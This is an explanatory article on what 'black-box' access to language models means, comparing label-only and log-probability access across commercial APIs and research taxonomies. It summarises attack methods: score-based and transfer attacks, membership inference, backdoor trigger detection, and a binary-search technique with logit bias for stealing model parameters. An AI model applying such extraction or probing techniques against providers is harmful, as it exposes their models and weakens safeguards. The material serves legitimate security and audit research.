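# Black-box access to language models, and whether methods that read logits count as black-box

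## What a user of a language model can see: text, scores and internals

Black-box access to a language model means being able to send it inputs and read its outputs without seeing the computation in between. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The companies that build the most capable models usually keep them on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive replies. Most outsiders who attack, test or audit such a model therefore work from replies alone, and what they can find out depends on what the replies contain. Some replies contain only text, while others also include numbers that show how highly the model scored each word relative to the alternatives. Researchers disagree on whether a method that needs those numbers still counts as black-box.

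### From text in to text out

A tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights, which are learned during training, stay the same from one query to the next. Anyone with the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input or a weight would change the output.

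At the end of the stack the network produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary: a raw score, positive or negative, for that token as the next piece of text. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiation makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Interfaces that report scores mostly report the natural logarithm of p_i, the log-probability, which equals z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). Logarithms are convenient here because the probability of a long text is a product of many small numbers, while its logarithm is a plain sum.

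A sampling step then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. Users can sometimes influence this step without seeing any scores. A "temperature" setting divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token. OpenAI also documents a logit_bias setting, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the user names. A value near −100 effectively bans the token, and a value near 100 effectively forces it.

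The chosen token is added to the text so far, and the network runs again to produce the next one. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates how much a single draw can affect the next. After the words "The sun", the token "also" is unlikely, but sampling will sometimes pick it, and "rises" then becomes more likely because of the book title *The Sun Also Rises*. A 500-token reply takes 500 such steps, each of which produces a complete set of logits.

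The user may not see everything this loop generates. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, and the provider may withhold that working. The provider may also run a filter. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers for cyber and biology misuse that run while the model is generating. They can pause the output for several seconds or block it, and they occasionally stop legitimate work. A refusal may therefore come from the model or from a separate classifier. Users cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count among the limits of black-box work in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

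The label is the model's final output, without any score. For a classifier, it is a class, such as "spam"; for a yes-or-no question, it is "yes" or "no"; for a chat model, it is the whole generated text.

### A worked example

If a network has a vocabulary of only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table compares this case with two others.

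| Logits (yes, no, maybe) | Probabilities | Log-probabilities | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 | yes |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | −0.02, −4.02, −5.02 | yes |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 | yes |

If the interface always returns the top token, a user who sees only labels gets "yes" in all three cases. The margin is very different, though. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, "yes" is about 2.7 times as likely as "no"; with 5, 1 and 0 it is about 55 times as likely. Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer "no" and is trying out different wordings of a prompt. A wording that moves the logits from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 0) has brought the attack much closer to success. The attacker can see that progress in the scores and cannot see it in the label. (If the interface samples at random, the attacker can send the same prompt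 many times and count the answers, so labels do give scores away, but slowly.)

The last row adds 10 to each logit in the first. This multiplies every exponential by exp(10), which cancels in the division, so the probabilities and log-probabilities stay the same. A user who sees only those values cannot tell whether the network produced (2, 1, 0) or (12, 11, 10). Log-probabilities do preserve the differences between tokens' logits. For example, −0.41 − (−1.41) = 1, which equals 2 − 1. A full list of log-probabilities therefore determines the logits up to one unknown additive constant at each position in the text.

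A shorter list of likely tokens gives the user less information. A user who sees only the probabilities of the two most likely tokens in the first row can work out that the remaining probability is 0.09, but not how it is divided among the other tokens, which would number many thousands in a real vocabulary.

### Levels of access

The steps above sort into three levels according to what the user can read.

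| Quantity | Label-only access | Score access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text or class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilities or log-probabilities | No | Yes, for all tokens or the top few | Yes |
| Raw logits | No | Only where the interface returns them | Yes |
| Activations | No | No | Yes |
| Weights and gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Output before a provider's filter acts on it | No | No | Yes, for a user who runs the model |

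Everyone counts label-only access as black-box, but people disagree about what to call score access. "Grey-box" is a common candidate. Casper and colleagues use it for any limited view of a model's inner workings, and give input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens), activations and sampling probabilities as examples. Their definition covers both a user who sees the probabilities of five tokens and a user who sees the activations of every layer, although the two differ greatly in what they can do.

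Casper and colleagues add two categories that cut across those in the table. With "de facto white-box" access, a user can indirectly run any computation on the model, including computing gradients and fine-tuning (further training), but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Users cannot get most of this information by querying the model, however many queries they send, and a person can have it without being able to query the model at all.

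### What a method reads, and from which model

People use these kinds of access for different purposes. An attack is a procedure that makes a model do something its developer tried to prevent, or that extracts something the developer meant to keep private. A red team is a group that carries out attacks to find failures before someone with worse intentions does. A detection method is a way to answer a question about a text or a model, such as whether a machine wrote an essay or whether a model carries a planted behaviour. The target model is the model that an attacker, monitor or auditor is trying to affect or learn about.

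Many methods also use a surrogate model, a fully open model that stands in for the target. For these methods, "black-box" is ambiguous unless we specify both what the method reads and which model it reads it from. For example, an attacker can download an open model, use its gradients to construct a harmful prompt, and then send that prompt to a closed commercial model. The attack needs white-box access to the surrogate but only label-only access to the target. Casper and colleagues accordingly list such transfer attacks among the techniques that black-box access permits.

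Detection of machine-written text separates the two models even more clearly. Radvand and colleagues distinguish the evaluator model, which assigns probabilities to a text, from the source that wrote it, which may be another language model or a human. Their tests are based on the average log-probability per token that the evaluator gives the text, and don't query the source. Calling such a detector "black-box" could mean either that it needs nothing from the suspected source or that it doesn't need exact probabilities from the evaluator. Radvand and colleagues use the word in the second sense, for a user who can only sample from the evaluator.

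A single response can contain outputs from two models. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced that developers could receive moderation scores in the same response as the generated text. Those scores come from a separate moderation model that rates the input and the output. They provide no direct information about the logits of the model that wrote the text, so receiving them does not give a user score access to that model.

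### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

OpenAI's Responses API can return each piece of output text with a list of its tokens, their log-probabilities and the log-probabilities of the top alternatives, according to its reference page, *Create a model response*, as of September 2026. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted a working request for the top 20 tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Because these fields hold log-probabilities rather than logits, they don't reveal the logits' additive constant even when they are filled.

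Models differ in whether they fill the fields, as developers who tested the GPT-5 series reported in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Some models returned an error stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. GPT-5.1 gave up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 gave the log-probability of the chosen token but failed with a server error when a developer asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 failed in the same way at first, but one developer later got 20 alternatives from it. These results come from users' tests rather than documentation, and they show that access can change from one week to the next without an announcement.

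OpenAI documents limits on access to log-probabilities in its GPT-6 series. Its changelog entry of 3 September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship at the time, states that the model does not support them, and gives no reason. Under the November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set "reasoning effort", which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that value, so developers can still get scores from them with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject it, as do the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models of the same month. If the log-probability rule also applies to the GPT-6.2 models, they too return text without scores, though this is an inference from the two guides.

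OpenAI also withholds the text of its models' reasoning. It charges for reasoning tokens and reports how many a reply used, but a developer can only request a summary or receive the reasoning in encrypted form to pass back in a later request. OpenAI has withheld this text since September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. It cited competitive advantage, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted as a wish to stop rivals from training models on the reasoning. OpenAI's current guide is consistent with that interpretation. The API discards reasoning items when a customer moves them to another organisation, which OpenAI describes as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. A black-box user of a reasoning model therefore reads only the last part of what the model generated.

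Google has changed its position on log-probabilities twice in under two years. In January 2025 a paper reported that neither Claude nor Gemini returned them. This was almost correct. Gemini 1.5 had a setting for them, but a user in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* hit the daily limit after three calls. In July 2025 Google officially introduced the feature for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, with scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Dong (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box".

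Google seems to have closed access to log-probabilities again in its newer Gemini models. One user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and now failed with a message that the model did not support log-probabilities. By August 2026, another user had found that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor 3.6 Flash returned them on either of Google's two interfaces, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A third noticed that Google's newer Interactions API leaves out the log-probability fields (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*). All of this evidence comes from users' posts, but the error message in the first is explicit.

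Anthropic's Claude API still exposes no token-level log-probabilities, according to a 2026 revision of a paper by Radvand and colleagues. They say the same of Google's Gemini Live API, but list Cohere's Chat API among those that do expose them.

Open-weight models are the exception to this narrowing. Radvand and colleagues list Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma as model families with published weights. Anyone who runs such a model can read its raw logits, including the additive constant, as well as its activations and gradients. OpenAI's open-weight models also give access to the raw reasoning that its API withholds. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI offers this reasoning to people who deploy the models, for analysis and safety research, and advises them not to show it to end users.

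## Whether a method that reads logits is still black-box

Researchers commonly call a method black-box if it needs only the target model's output logits or labels. No single author or standards body set this convention, the logit-or-label rule. For example, Ghosh and Rusert (2024) apply it in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, where they assume an attacker who receives a label and a confidence score for each query. They cite six papers from 2018 to 2021 as precedents for calling this black-box, but add that some earlier researchers called it "grey-box" because the attacker sees probabilities.

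The rule concerns what a method needs, so a person who holds the weights can still run a black-box method. It applies only to the target model, so the user may have full access to a surrogate's internals. "Output logits" means the scores from the final layer, not the activations of earlier layers. Probabilities and log-probabilities also qualify, since they are computed from the logits alone. A method that reads a score for every token in the vocabulary therefore counts as black-box, as does one that reads only a single "yes" or "no". The rule covers only what the user reads, not which settings the user may change.

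### The nearest official wording

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy describes query access as the ability to submit queries and receive predictions, meaning "labels or model confidences". It lists query access as the capability behind black-box evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong.

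Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based ones. A score-based attacker obtains confidence scores or logits and often uses them to estimate gradients. To do this, the attacker changes one feature of the input slightly, queries the model again, and divides the change in the score by the size of the step. Computing a gradient directly requires white-box access, but this estimate uses only scores. A decision-based attacker sees only the final label. The earliest decision-based method, the Boundary Attack, takes random steps along the border between two labels and rejects the steps that don't help. Vassilev and colleagues call the decision-based setting more restrictive, but they use "black-box" for both.

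This is close to the logit-or-label rule, but not quite the same. Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box attack by how little the attacker knows about the system, and treat query access separately, as a capability. Their grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model but knows nothing about its training data would be a grey-box attacker under their definition and a white-box attacker under most others.

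Vassilev and colleagues discuss score-based and decision-based attacks in a chapter on predictive models, such as image classifiers. In the chapter on generative models, they write that query access varies in how rich the returned output is, "with or without log probabilities". Query access can therefore include log-probabilities for language models too, but they call score-based attacks black-box only in the earlier chapter. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues note that different communities use different terms.

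### One kind of access, three names

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, also calls score access "black-box" but puts it in its own category. The paper defines three settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker can observe internal states and compute gradients. In "Blackbox (with logits)", the attacker receives scores, such as logits or probabilities, for all possible classes or tokens. In "Blackbox (generation only)", the attacker sees only the generated text, or a single predicted class without a score.

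The term "black-box" fits less well in work on backdoors, which some researchers call trojans. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) call their detector black-box, although it needs the target model's output logits and tokenizer. They acknowledge that this deviates "slightly" from black-box methods that work at the level of text.

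The usual alternative term is "grey-box". *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit of attacks and defences for language models, defines grey-box attacks as those that typically rely on queries, output text and log-probabilities. Its black-box attacker has only queries and output text. The paper is inconsistent about two attacks, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, classifying them as grey-box when describing the toolkit and as white-box when surveying earlier work.

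Membership inference researchers draw the line in nearly the same place. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) let a grey-box adversary see each token's logits and how the target model splits text into tokens, while a black-box adversary can only observe how the model continues a text. They sometimes call the second setting "strict black-box", which suggests they expect some readers to understand "black-box" more loosely.

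Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the same black-, grey- and white-box categories for the access that AI companies give to outside evaluators. They count viewing log-probabilities or logits as grey-box, along with observing internal activations. They also list logits under white-box access, where "full access" includes changing them as well as viewing them. This taxonomy builds on the 2024 audit paper by Casper and colleagues, and Casper is an author of both papers, so their agreement on "grey-box" is not independent evidence of how the field uses the word.

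*DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting machine-written text, calls a setting white-box when the detector has the source model's output probability for each token, and black-box when it has only the generated text. Elsewhere, it uses the two terms for whether the source model is known or unknown. Under either definition, a setting can be white-box without access to the model's weights or activations.

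| Source | Subject | Labels or text only | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks on classifiers | Black-box (decision-based) | Black-box (score-based) |
| Ghosh and Rusert | Attacks on text classifiers | No separate name | Black-box |
| Nasr and colleagues | Attacks on defended language models | Black-box (generation only) | Black-box (with logits) |
| Bhasin and colleagues | Backdoor detection | Black-box | Black-box, with a caveat |
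| Zhang and colleagues | Attacks on language models | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Niu and colleagues | Membership inference | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Charnock and colleagues | External evaluation | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Zeng and colleagues | Detection of machine-written text | Black-box | White-box |

The disagreement is only in the last column. Part of it probably comes from the different distinctions each group needs to make. An attack researcher who wants to separate gradient-based methods from the rest can group scores and labels together. A detection researcher often has a method that works well with the source model's probabilities and badly without them, and so needs to distinguish access to scores from access to text alone.

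"Grey-box" also describes access that has nothing to do with scores. Vassilev and colleagues use it to mean partial knowledge of the system. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on custom data, and Anthropic researchers who study honesty in language models also use the word for fine-tuning. Without a definition, a reader can't tell whether a "grey-box" method reads scores or fine-tunes the model.

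### The argument for the rule

To treat a system as a black box is to study it only through its inputs and outputs. A language model, considered as a network, maps a text to a list of logits. The logits are its output, so reading them is still black-box access.

Logits depend only on the function a network computes, so they can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the order of the activations but leaves the logits the same for every input. A user who reads only logits can never tell the original network from the swapped one, while a user who reads activations can do it with one query.

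The sampled token is no more the model's output than the logits are, because a short piece of code outside the network picks the token using the logits. Anyone who counts reading the token as black-box access therefore needs a further reason to say that reading the logits is not.

#### Where the output is

One such reason is that customers use a deployed system rather than a bare network, and that system's output is text that has been sampled and often filtered. To the customer, the logits are an intermediate quantity, just as the activations are. Charnock and colleagues put logits in their white-box category and describe them as "pre-decoded outputs", which fits this view.

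The objection is correct that the network and the system compute different functions, and that the argument for the rule rests on an unstated choice of the network's function. But this does not mean that logits are always internal to the system. If an interface returns log-probabilities along with the text, they are part of the system's output. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as using interfaces that are available for normal use, which would include this one.

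However, if "black-box" is defined by the interface, the same log-probability-based detector would be black-box on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reportedly no longer returns log-probabilities. The logit-or-label rule avoids this by classifying a method by what it needs, but the classification is less informative about where the method will run.

#### Whether the method works on closed models

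Many people take "black-box" to mean that a method works on a commercial model whose weights they don't have. Niu and colleagues point out that most membership inference methods need per-token logits or probabilities, so they can't run on proprietary models that return only text. Calling those methods black-box would mislead a reader who wanted to test such a model.

Ghosh and Rusert motivate black-box research partly by noting that access to weights may be unrealistic for models deployed online. Their attack is black-box in that it doesn't use weights, but it reads class probabilities, which those models may not return either. Their algorithm, BinarySelect, looks for the word that most influences a text classifier. It splits the text in two, removes each half in turn, and picks the half whose removal lowers the probability of the current class more. It repeats this on that half until one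 word is left. For a text of n words this takes about 2 log₂(n) queries, whereas removing the words one at a time takes n. On IMDB film reviews, BinarySelect needed 17.2 queries on average to find its first word, and the one-at-a-time method needed 230.6.

Each of those comparisons depends on a probability. If the label stays the same whichever half is missing, a user who sees only labels can't tell which half mattered, and the search stops at the first split. BinarySelect is black-box under the rule, but it doesn't work as designed on an interface that returns only a label.

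This is the most practical objection to the rule, and it is more pressing now that OpenAI and Google have withdrawn scores from some of their newest models. But defining "black-box" as text-only would not guarantee that the promise holds. Niu and colleagues make up for the missing logits by asking the model for the next word many times and counting how often it produces the expected word or a similar one. They repeat this for every word of the text in three different contexts. With their standard 100 samples per word in each context, a 32-word text requires 9,600 samples. To control the cost, they reduced the 100 samples to 10 on the benchmark they used for commercial models.

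The text-only category can also include access that the public doesn't have. Charnock and colleagues' black-box category includes querying versions of a model that haven't had harmlessness training, sampling from checkpoints saved during training, and switching off safety classifiers. An evaluator who does these things reads only text, but an ordinary customer could not repeat the work. Whether a method can be run on a particular closed model depends on the model's interface and the user's budget, and a colour label such as "black-box" doesn't convey both.

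#### What logits reveal about the inside

The remaining objection is that logits are close to the network's internal state. The final layer produces them by multiplying the last list of activations by a fixed matrix, so enough logits reveal facts about that matrix. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others that recovered the hidden dimension (the length of that list of activations) and the final matrix of commercial models, up to symmetries. On this view, someone who can work out part of a network's weights from its logits has seen inside it.

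But reading an internal quantity is different from inferring it. Vassilev and colleagues describe the models in the extraction work as "black-box production LLMs", which makes sense because the attackers never had direct access to the weights they recovered. The qualification "up to symmetries" fits the example of the swapped neurons, because the attackers can't recover differences that leave the function unchanged.

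The objection would also apply to labels, since repeated sampling lets a user estimate the probabilities behind them. If a model stopped being a black box whenever its outputs allowed inferences about its internals, hardly any model that people can query would be one. The objection does show that "black-box" doesn't guarantee secrecy. A provider that returns scores reveals more than one that returns text, and a definition that doesn't distinguish the two is a poor guide for a provider deciding which to offer.

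### Two named tiers

Nasr and colleagues split black-box access into "black-box with logits", which corresponds to score access, and "black-box, generation only", which corresponds to label-only access. This keeps what is right in the rule, because both tiers still exclude weights, activations and gradients. It also removes most of the trouble, because the names specify where the user reads the output, so nobody has to decide whether the network or the deployed system is the real box. A reader who needs a method for a text-only interface can look for "generation only", and a provider worried about leaks can see which methods depend on scores.

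Having two tiers doesn't help when a document attaches consequences to the single word "black-box". Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for evaluators and believe that these match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They match black-box access to "best practice" and grey-box access to "the state of the art". An evaluator who receives text and log-probabilities has black-box access under the logit-or-label rule, but also has part of what Charnock and colleagues require for the higher standard. A company and a regulator who used the word differently could agree on what the evaluator received but disagree about whether it was enough. It is safer for such documents to list the quantities the evaluator will receive.

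### Hard cases

The table applies the logit-or-label rule to eight kinds of access and compares the results with the taxonomy for external evaluators.

| What the method uses | Logit-or-label rule | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Top-five log-probabilities | Black-box, score access | Grey-box |
| A bias setting on tokens | Black-box | Grey-box, if it counts as a sampling parameter |
| A surrogate's logits | Black-box for the target | Not listed |
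| Visible raw reasoning | Black-box, label-only | Black-box |
| Input embeddings | Not black-box | Grey-box |
| A fine-tuning interface | Not black-box | Grey-box, or white-box with a custom loss function |
| A one-bit moderation verdict | Black-box, label-only, for the moderation model | Grey-box |
| A confidence stated in words | Black-box, label-only | Not listed |

Top-five log-probabilities are scores, so a method that needs nothing else is black-box under the rule. They fit neither tier in the scheme of Nasr and colleagues, because "with logits" means scores for all possible tokens and "generation only" means no scores at all. Whether five scores are enough depends on the method. The backdoor detector of Bhasin and colleagues begins by giving the suspect model and a clean model the same neutral input. It then compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token in the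 vocabulary as the next one, and keeps the tokens with the largest differences as possible parts of a trigger. With only five scores from each model, almost all of that comparison would be impossible. BinarySelect, by contrast, needs the probability of only one class, and a top-five list for a four-class classifier would always include it. A method's description should therefore give the number of scores it needs.

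Adding a bias to a token's logit gives the user an extra input but no new kind of output. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly treat it as a variation in query access, specifically in how much control the user has over generation. However, a user who reads only labels can use the bias to measure the gap between two logits. Suppose the interface always returns the top token, and the logits for "yes" and "no" are 2 and 1. The answer changes to "no" once the user adds a bias of more than 1 to that token. If the logits are 5 and 1, the bias must exceed 4. An interface that returns text and accepts a bias therefore offers, in effect, more than label-only access, and the description of a method that depends on the bias setting should say so.

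**A surrogate's logits.** In DALD, Zeng and colleagues fine-tune an open model, Llama 2 7B, on 5,000 prompts and responses from the target, then use Llama's probabilities to judge whether a text is machine-written. They need full access to Llama but only text from the target, so the method is black-box under the rule. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, they took the responses from a public collection of conversations, so they did not have to query the target to train the surrogate. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a substitute model on scores obtained from the target, and others who build substitutes without querying it. A method that uses a surrogate may therefore have score access, label-only access or no query access to the target.

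**Visible reasoning.** Raw reasoning is text that the model generated, so it counts as a label, and Charnock and colleagues also class it as black-box. Anyone who excludes logits because they count only the final answer as a system's output would have to exclude raw reasoning too, since it also comes before the answer. A person who accepts raw reasoning as black-box but rejects log-probabilities must be relying on a distinction between text and numbers instead. The rule avoids this problem, but a method that needs raw reasoning still won't run on an API that returns only a summary of it.

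**Embeddings.** The input embeddings of a chat model are neither logits nor labels, and a user who reads them sees the first stage of the computation. Some companies also sell separate embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that other programs can compare. The rule mentions only logits and labels, but the argument for it would also make a method that reads this list black-box, because the list is the model's output. The rule's wording suits language models and classifiers but needs adjusting for other kinds of network.

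A fine-tuning interface lets a customer upload training examples to a provider and query the resulting model without seeing its weights. The customer's access is black-box in what it lets them read, but they also change the function that the model computes, so a method that depends on such changes needs more than the original model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues class public fine-tuning interfaces as "model control", together with openly available weights, rather than as query access. Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning on custom data grey-box. They call fine-tuning with a custom loss function white-box, because the custom loss function lets the evaluator decide how the training updates the parameters.

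A one-bit moderation verdict such as "flagged" is a label, but like OpenAI's moderation scores, it comes from a separate classifier. It therefore gives label-only access to someone attacking that classifier, but not to someone studying the language model behind it. Charnock and colleagues class access to classifier responses as grey-box, while their black-box category includes the power to switch the classifiers off. Under their scheme, an evaluator who sees one bit from a classifier has deeper access than one who reads thousands of words of raw reasoning. That ordering can make sense if the aim is to protect the classifier from attackers, but it doesn't reflect how much information the evaluator gets.

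When a user asks a model how sure it is and it answers "90%", that answer is generated text, sampled like any other. The model might write "90%" after an answer whose own token had a probability of 0.67. Label-only access is enough for a method that collects such statements, even though the method ends up with numbers. In NIST's wording, Vassilev and colleagues use "model confidences" to mean scores that the model computes and the interface returns, not confidence stated in generated text.

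## How much more logits reveal than labels

The two tiers of black-box access differ in how much a user can learn from one query, which information theory measures in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and a reply with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits. A "yes" or "no" verdict therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits.

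A reply gives the most information it can only if the user thinks every possible value is equally likely beforehand. A filter that flags one input in a hundred gives about 0.08 bits per verdict on average, because the user could nearly always have guessed the answer. Longer replies can give more, up to about 8,300 bits for 500 tokens. But each token comes from a different distribution, because the preceding text has changed, so the user gets only one draw from each distribution.

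Suppose an interface returns a score for all 100,000 tokens, with scores that span a range of 32 and are rounded to the nearest 0.001. Each score has about 32,000 possible values, or about 15 bits, so the whole list could carry up to 1.5 million bits. That is about 90,000 times the maximum for a single token. If the interface returns only the top five tokens with their log-probabilities, the maximum falls to about 158 bits, which is still more than nine times that of a single token.

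These figures are for one query, but a user can send many. How many queries a user needs to learn from labels what logits reveal in one depends on how likely the token is and on which settings the interface accepts.

### Estimating a probability by repeated sampling

A user who sees only text can estimate a token's probability by counting how often it comes up in repeated samples. If the token has probability p and the user draws n samples, the expected count is np and its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the expected count gives the relative error, e = √((1 − p)/(np)). Solving for n gives

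n = (1 − p) / (p e²)

| Probability p | Samples for a 10% error | Chance that 1,000 samples miss the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | About 100 million | 99.9% |

The 10% is one standard deviation, so about a third of estimates will be off by more than that. Estimating a rare token's probability this precisely requires sampling until the token has appeared about 100 times. Halving the error requires four times as many samples.

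A 10% error in a token's probability is an error of about 0.1 in its log-probability. An interface that reports log-probabilities to three decimal places is about a hundred times more precise than that. A user would need about a million samples to match this precision, even for a token with a probability of 0.5.

Radvand and colleagues use sampling to test whether a particular model wrote a text when that model's interface returns no scores. At each position in the text, they give the evaluator model everything that comes before and draw m possible next tokens. The fraction of draws that match the token actually in the text, Y_n, is the estimated probability p̂_n(Y_n). For a text of N tokens they then compute

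l̂ = −(1/N) Σ_n log p̂_n(Y_n)

This is the empirical log-perplexity, which is low when the evaluator assigns the text high probability. They use the same draws to estimate the evaluator's average entropy, which is roughly the log-perplexity to expect if the evaluator generated the text. The test attributes the text to the evaluator if the two numbers are within a chosen distance t.

The formula fails if a token in the text never appears among the draws. Its estimated probability is then zero, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the average becomes infinite regardless of the other tokens. This would happen often. If a text contains ten tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, the chance that 1,000 draws per position produce all ten is about 1%. A program can replace the zeros with a small floor, but the result then depends partly on the floor. After 1,000 draws without the token,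 a user can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.003, so its log-probability could be −6 or −16.

The entropy estimate also tends to be too low, because missing tokens contribute nothing to it. With ten draws, it can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3.

Radvand and colleagues tested the method on open models, for which they could also compute the exact probabilities. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that the test caught when it wrongly flagged at most 1% of human-written texts.

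| Evaluator and type of text | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, creative writing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B, creative writing | 25% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B, news | 3% | 37% | 71% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia passages | 2% | 22% | 50% | 87% |

Ten draws per token can be enough for creative writing, but on Wikipedia passages, results with Llama 3 fell well short of those from exact probabilities even with 1,000 draws. Radvand and colleagues explain that human and machine continuations of factual passages are often similar, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter more. At 1,000 draws per token, a 200-token text requires 200,000 samples.

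They also prove that a large enough number of draws per position, m, gives error guarantees similar to those for exact probabilities. It is enough for m to be log(2N/δ)/(2ε²), where N is the number of tokens in the text, δ is the tolerated chance of a bad estimate, and ε is at most 1/(2K) for a vocabulary of K tokens. For K = 100,000, N = 500 and δ = 0.01, this is at least 230 billion draws per position. The number is so large because the proof requires accurate estimates for the whole vocabulary, including the rarest tokens. Only the experiments therefore support using 1,000 draws.

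### What the sampling estimate assumes

The samples must all come from the same distribution. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, the count mixes two models. The interface must also let the user supply the start of the reply, because otherwise the user can't find out what the model would write next partway through a given text.

The user also needs to know the temperature. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes "yes" about 7.4 times as likely as "no" instead of 2.7 times. Otherwise, the user can't tell whether one answer is much more likely because its logit is much higher or because the temperature is low.

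A filter that blocks some replies more often than others changes the count. The user then estimates how common each reply is among those that pass the filter, which may differ greatly from how common it is among all the replies the model generates.

Repeated sampling doesn't estimate the log-probability that a reasoning model would return with a single reply, because the model writes new reasoning for each sample. If a user asks a question 1,000 times and gets "yes" 700 times, the 70% is an average over 1,000 different pieces of reasoning. A log-probability returned with one reply would measure how likely "yes" was after that reply's reasoning, and it could be close to 100% in all 700 "yes" replies. For some purposes the average is more useful.

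### Turning labels into scores with a token bias

Rare tokens take far fewer queries to measure if the interface accepts a bias on individual tokens and always returns the top token. As in the earlier "yes" and "no" example, the bias needed to put a token on top equals the gap between its logit and the top token's. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find this bias by binary search.

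A token whose logit is 13.8 below the top one has a probability of about 0.000001 if the top token's probability is close to 1. A user who knows only that the gap is between 0 and 32 can measure it by adding a bias to the token's logit and checking whether the token appears. With a bias of 16 it appears, so the gap is less than 16. It doesn't appear with 8 or 12 but does with 14, so after four queries the gap must be between 12 and 14. Each further query halves the interval, and after 15 queries in total it is 32/2¹⁵ wide, or about 0.001. Sampling would take about 100 million queries and leave an error a hundred times larger.

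A score of that range and precision has 15 bits, so a search that gets one bit per query needs all 15 queries. The search gives only the gap. To convert the gap into a probability, the user also needs the probability of the top token, which usually appears often enough to estimate by sampling.

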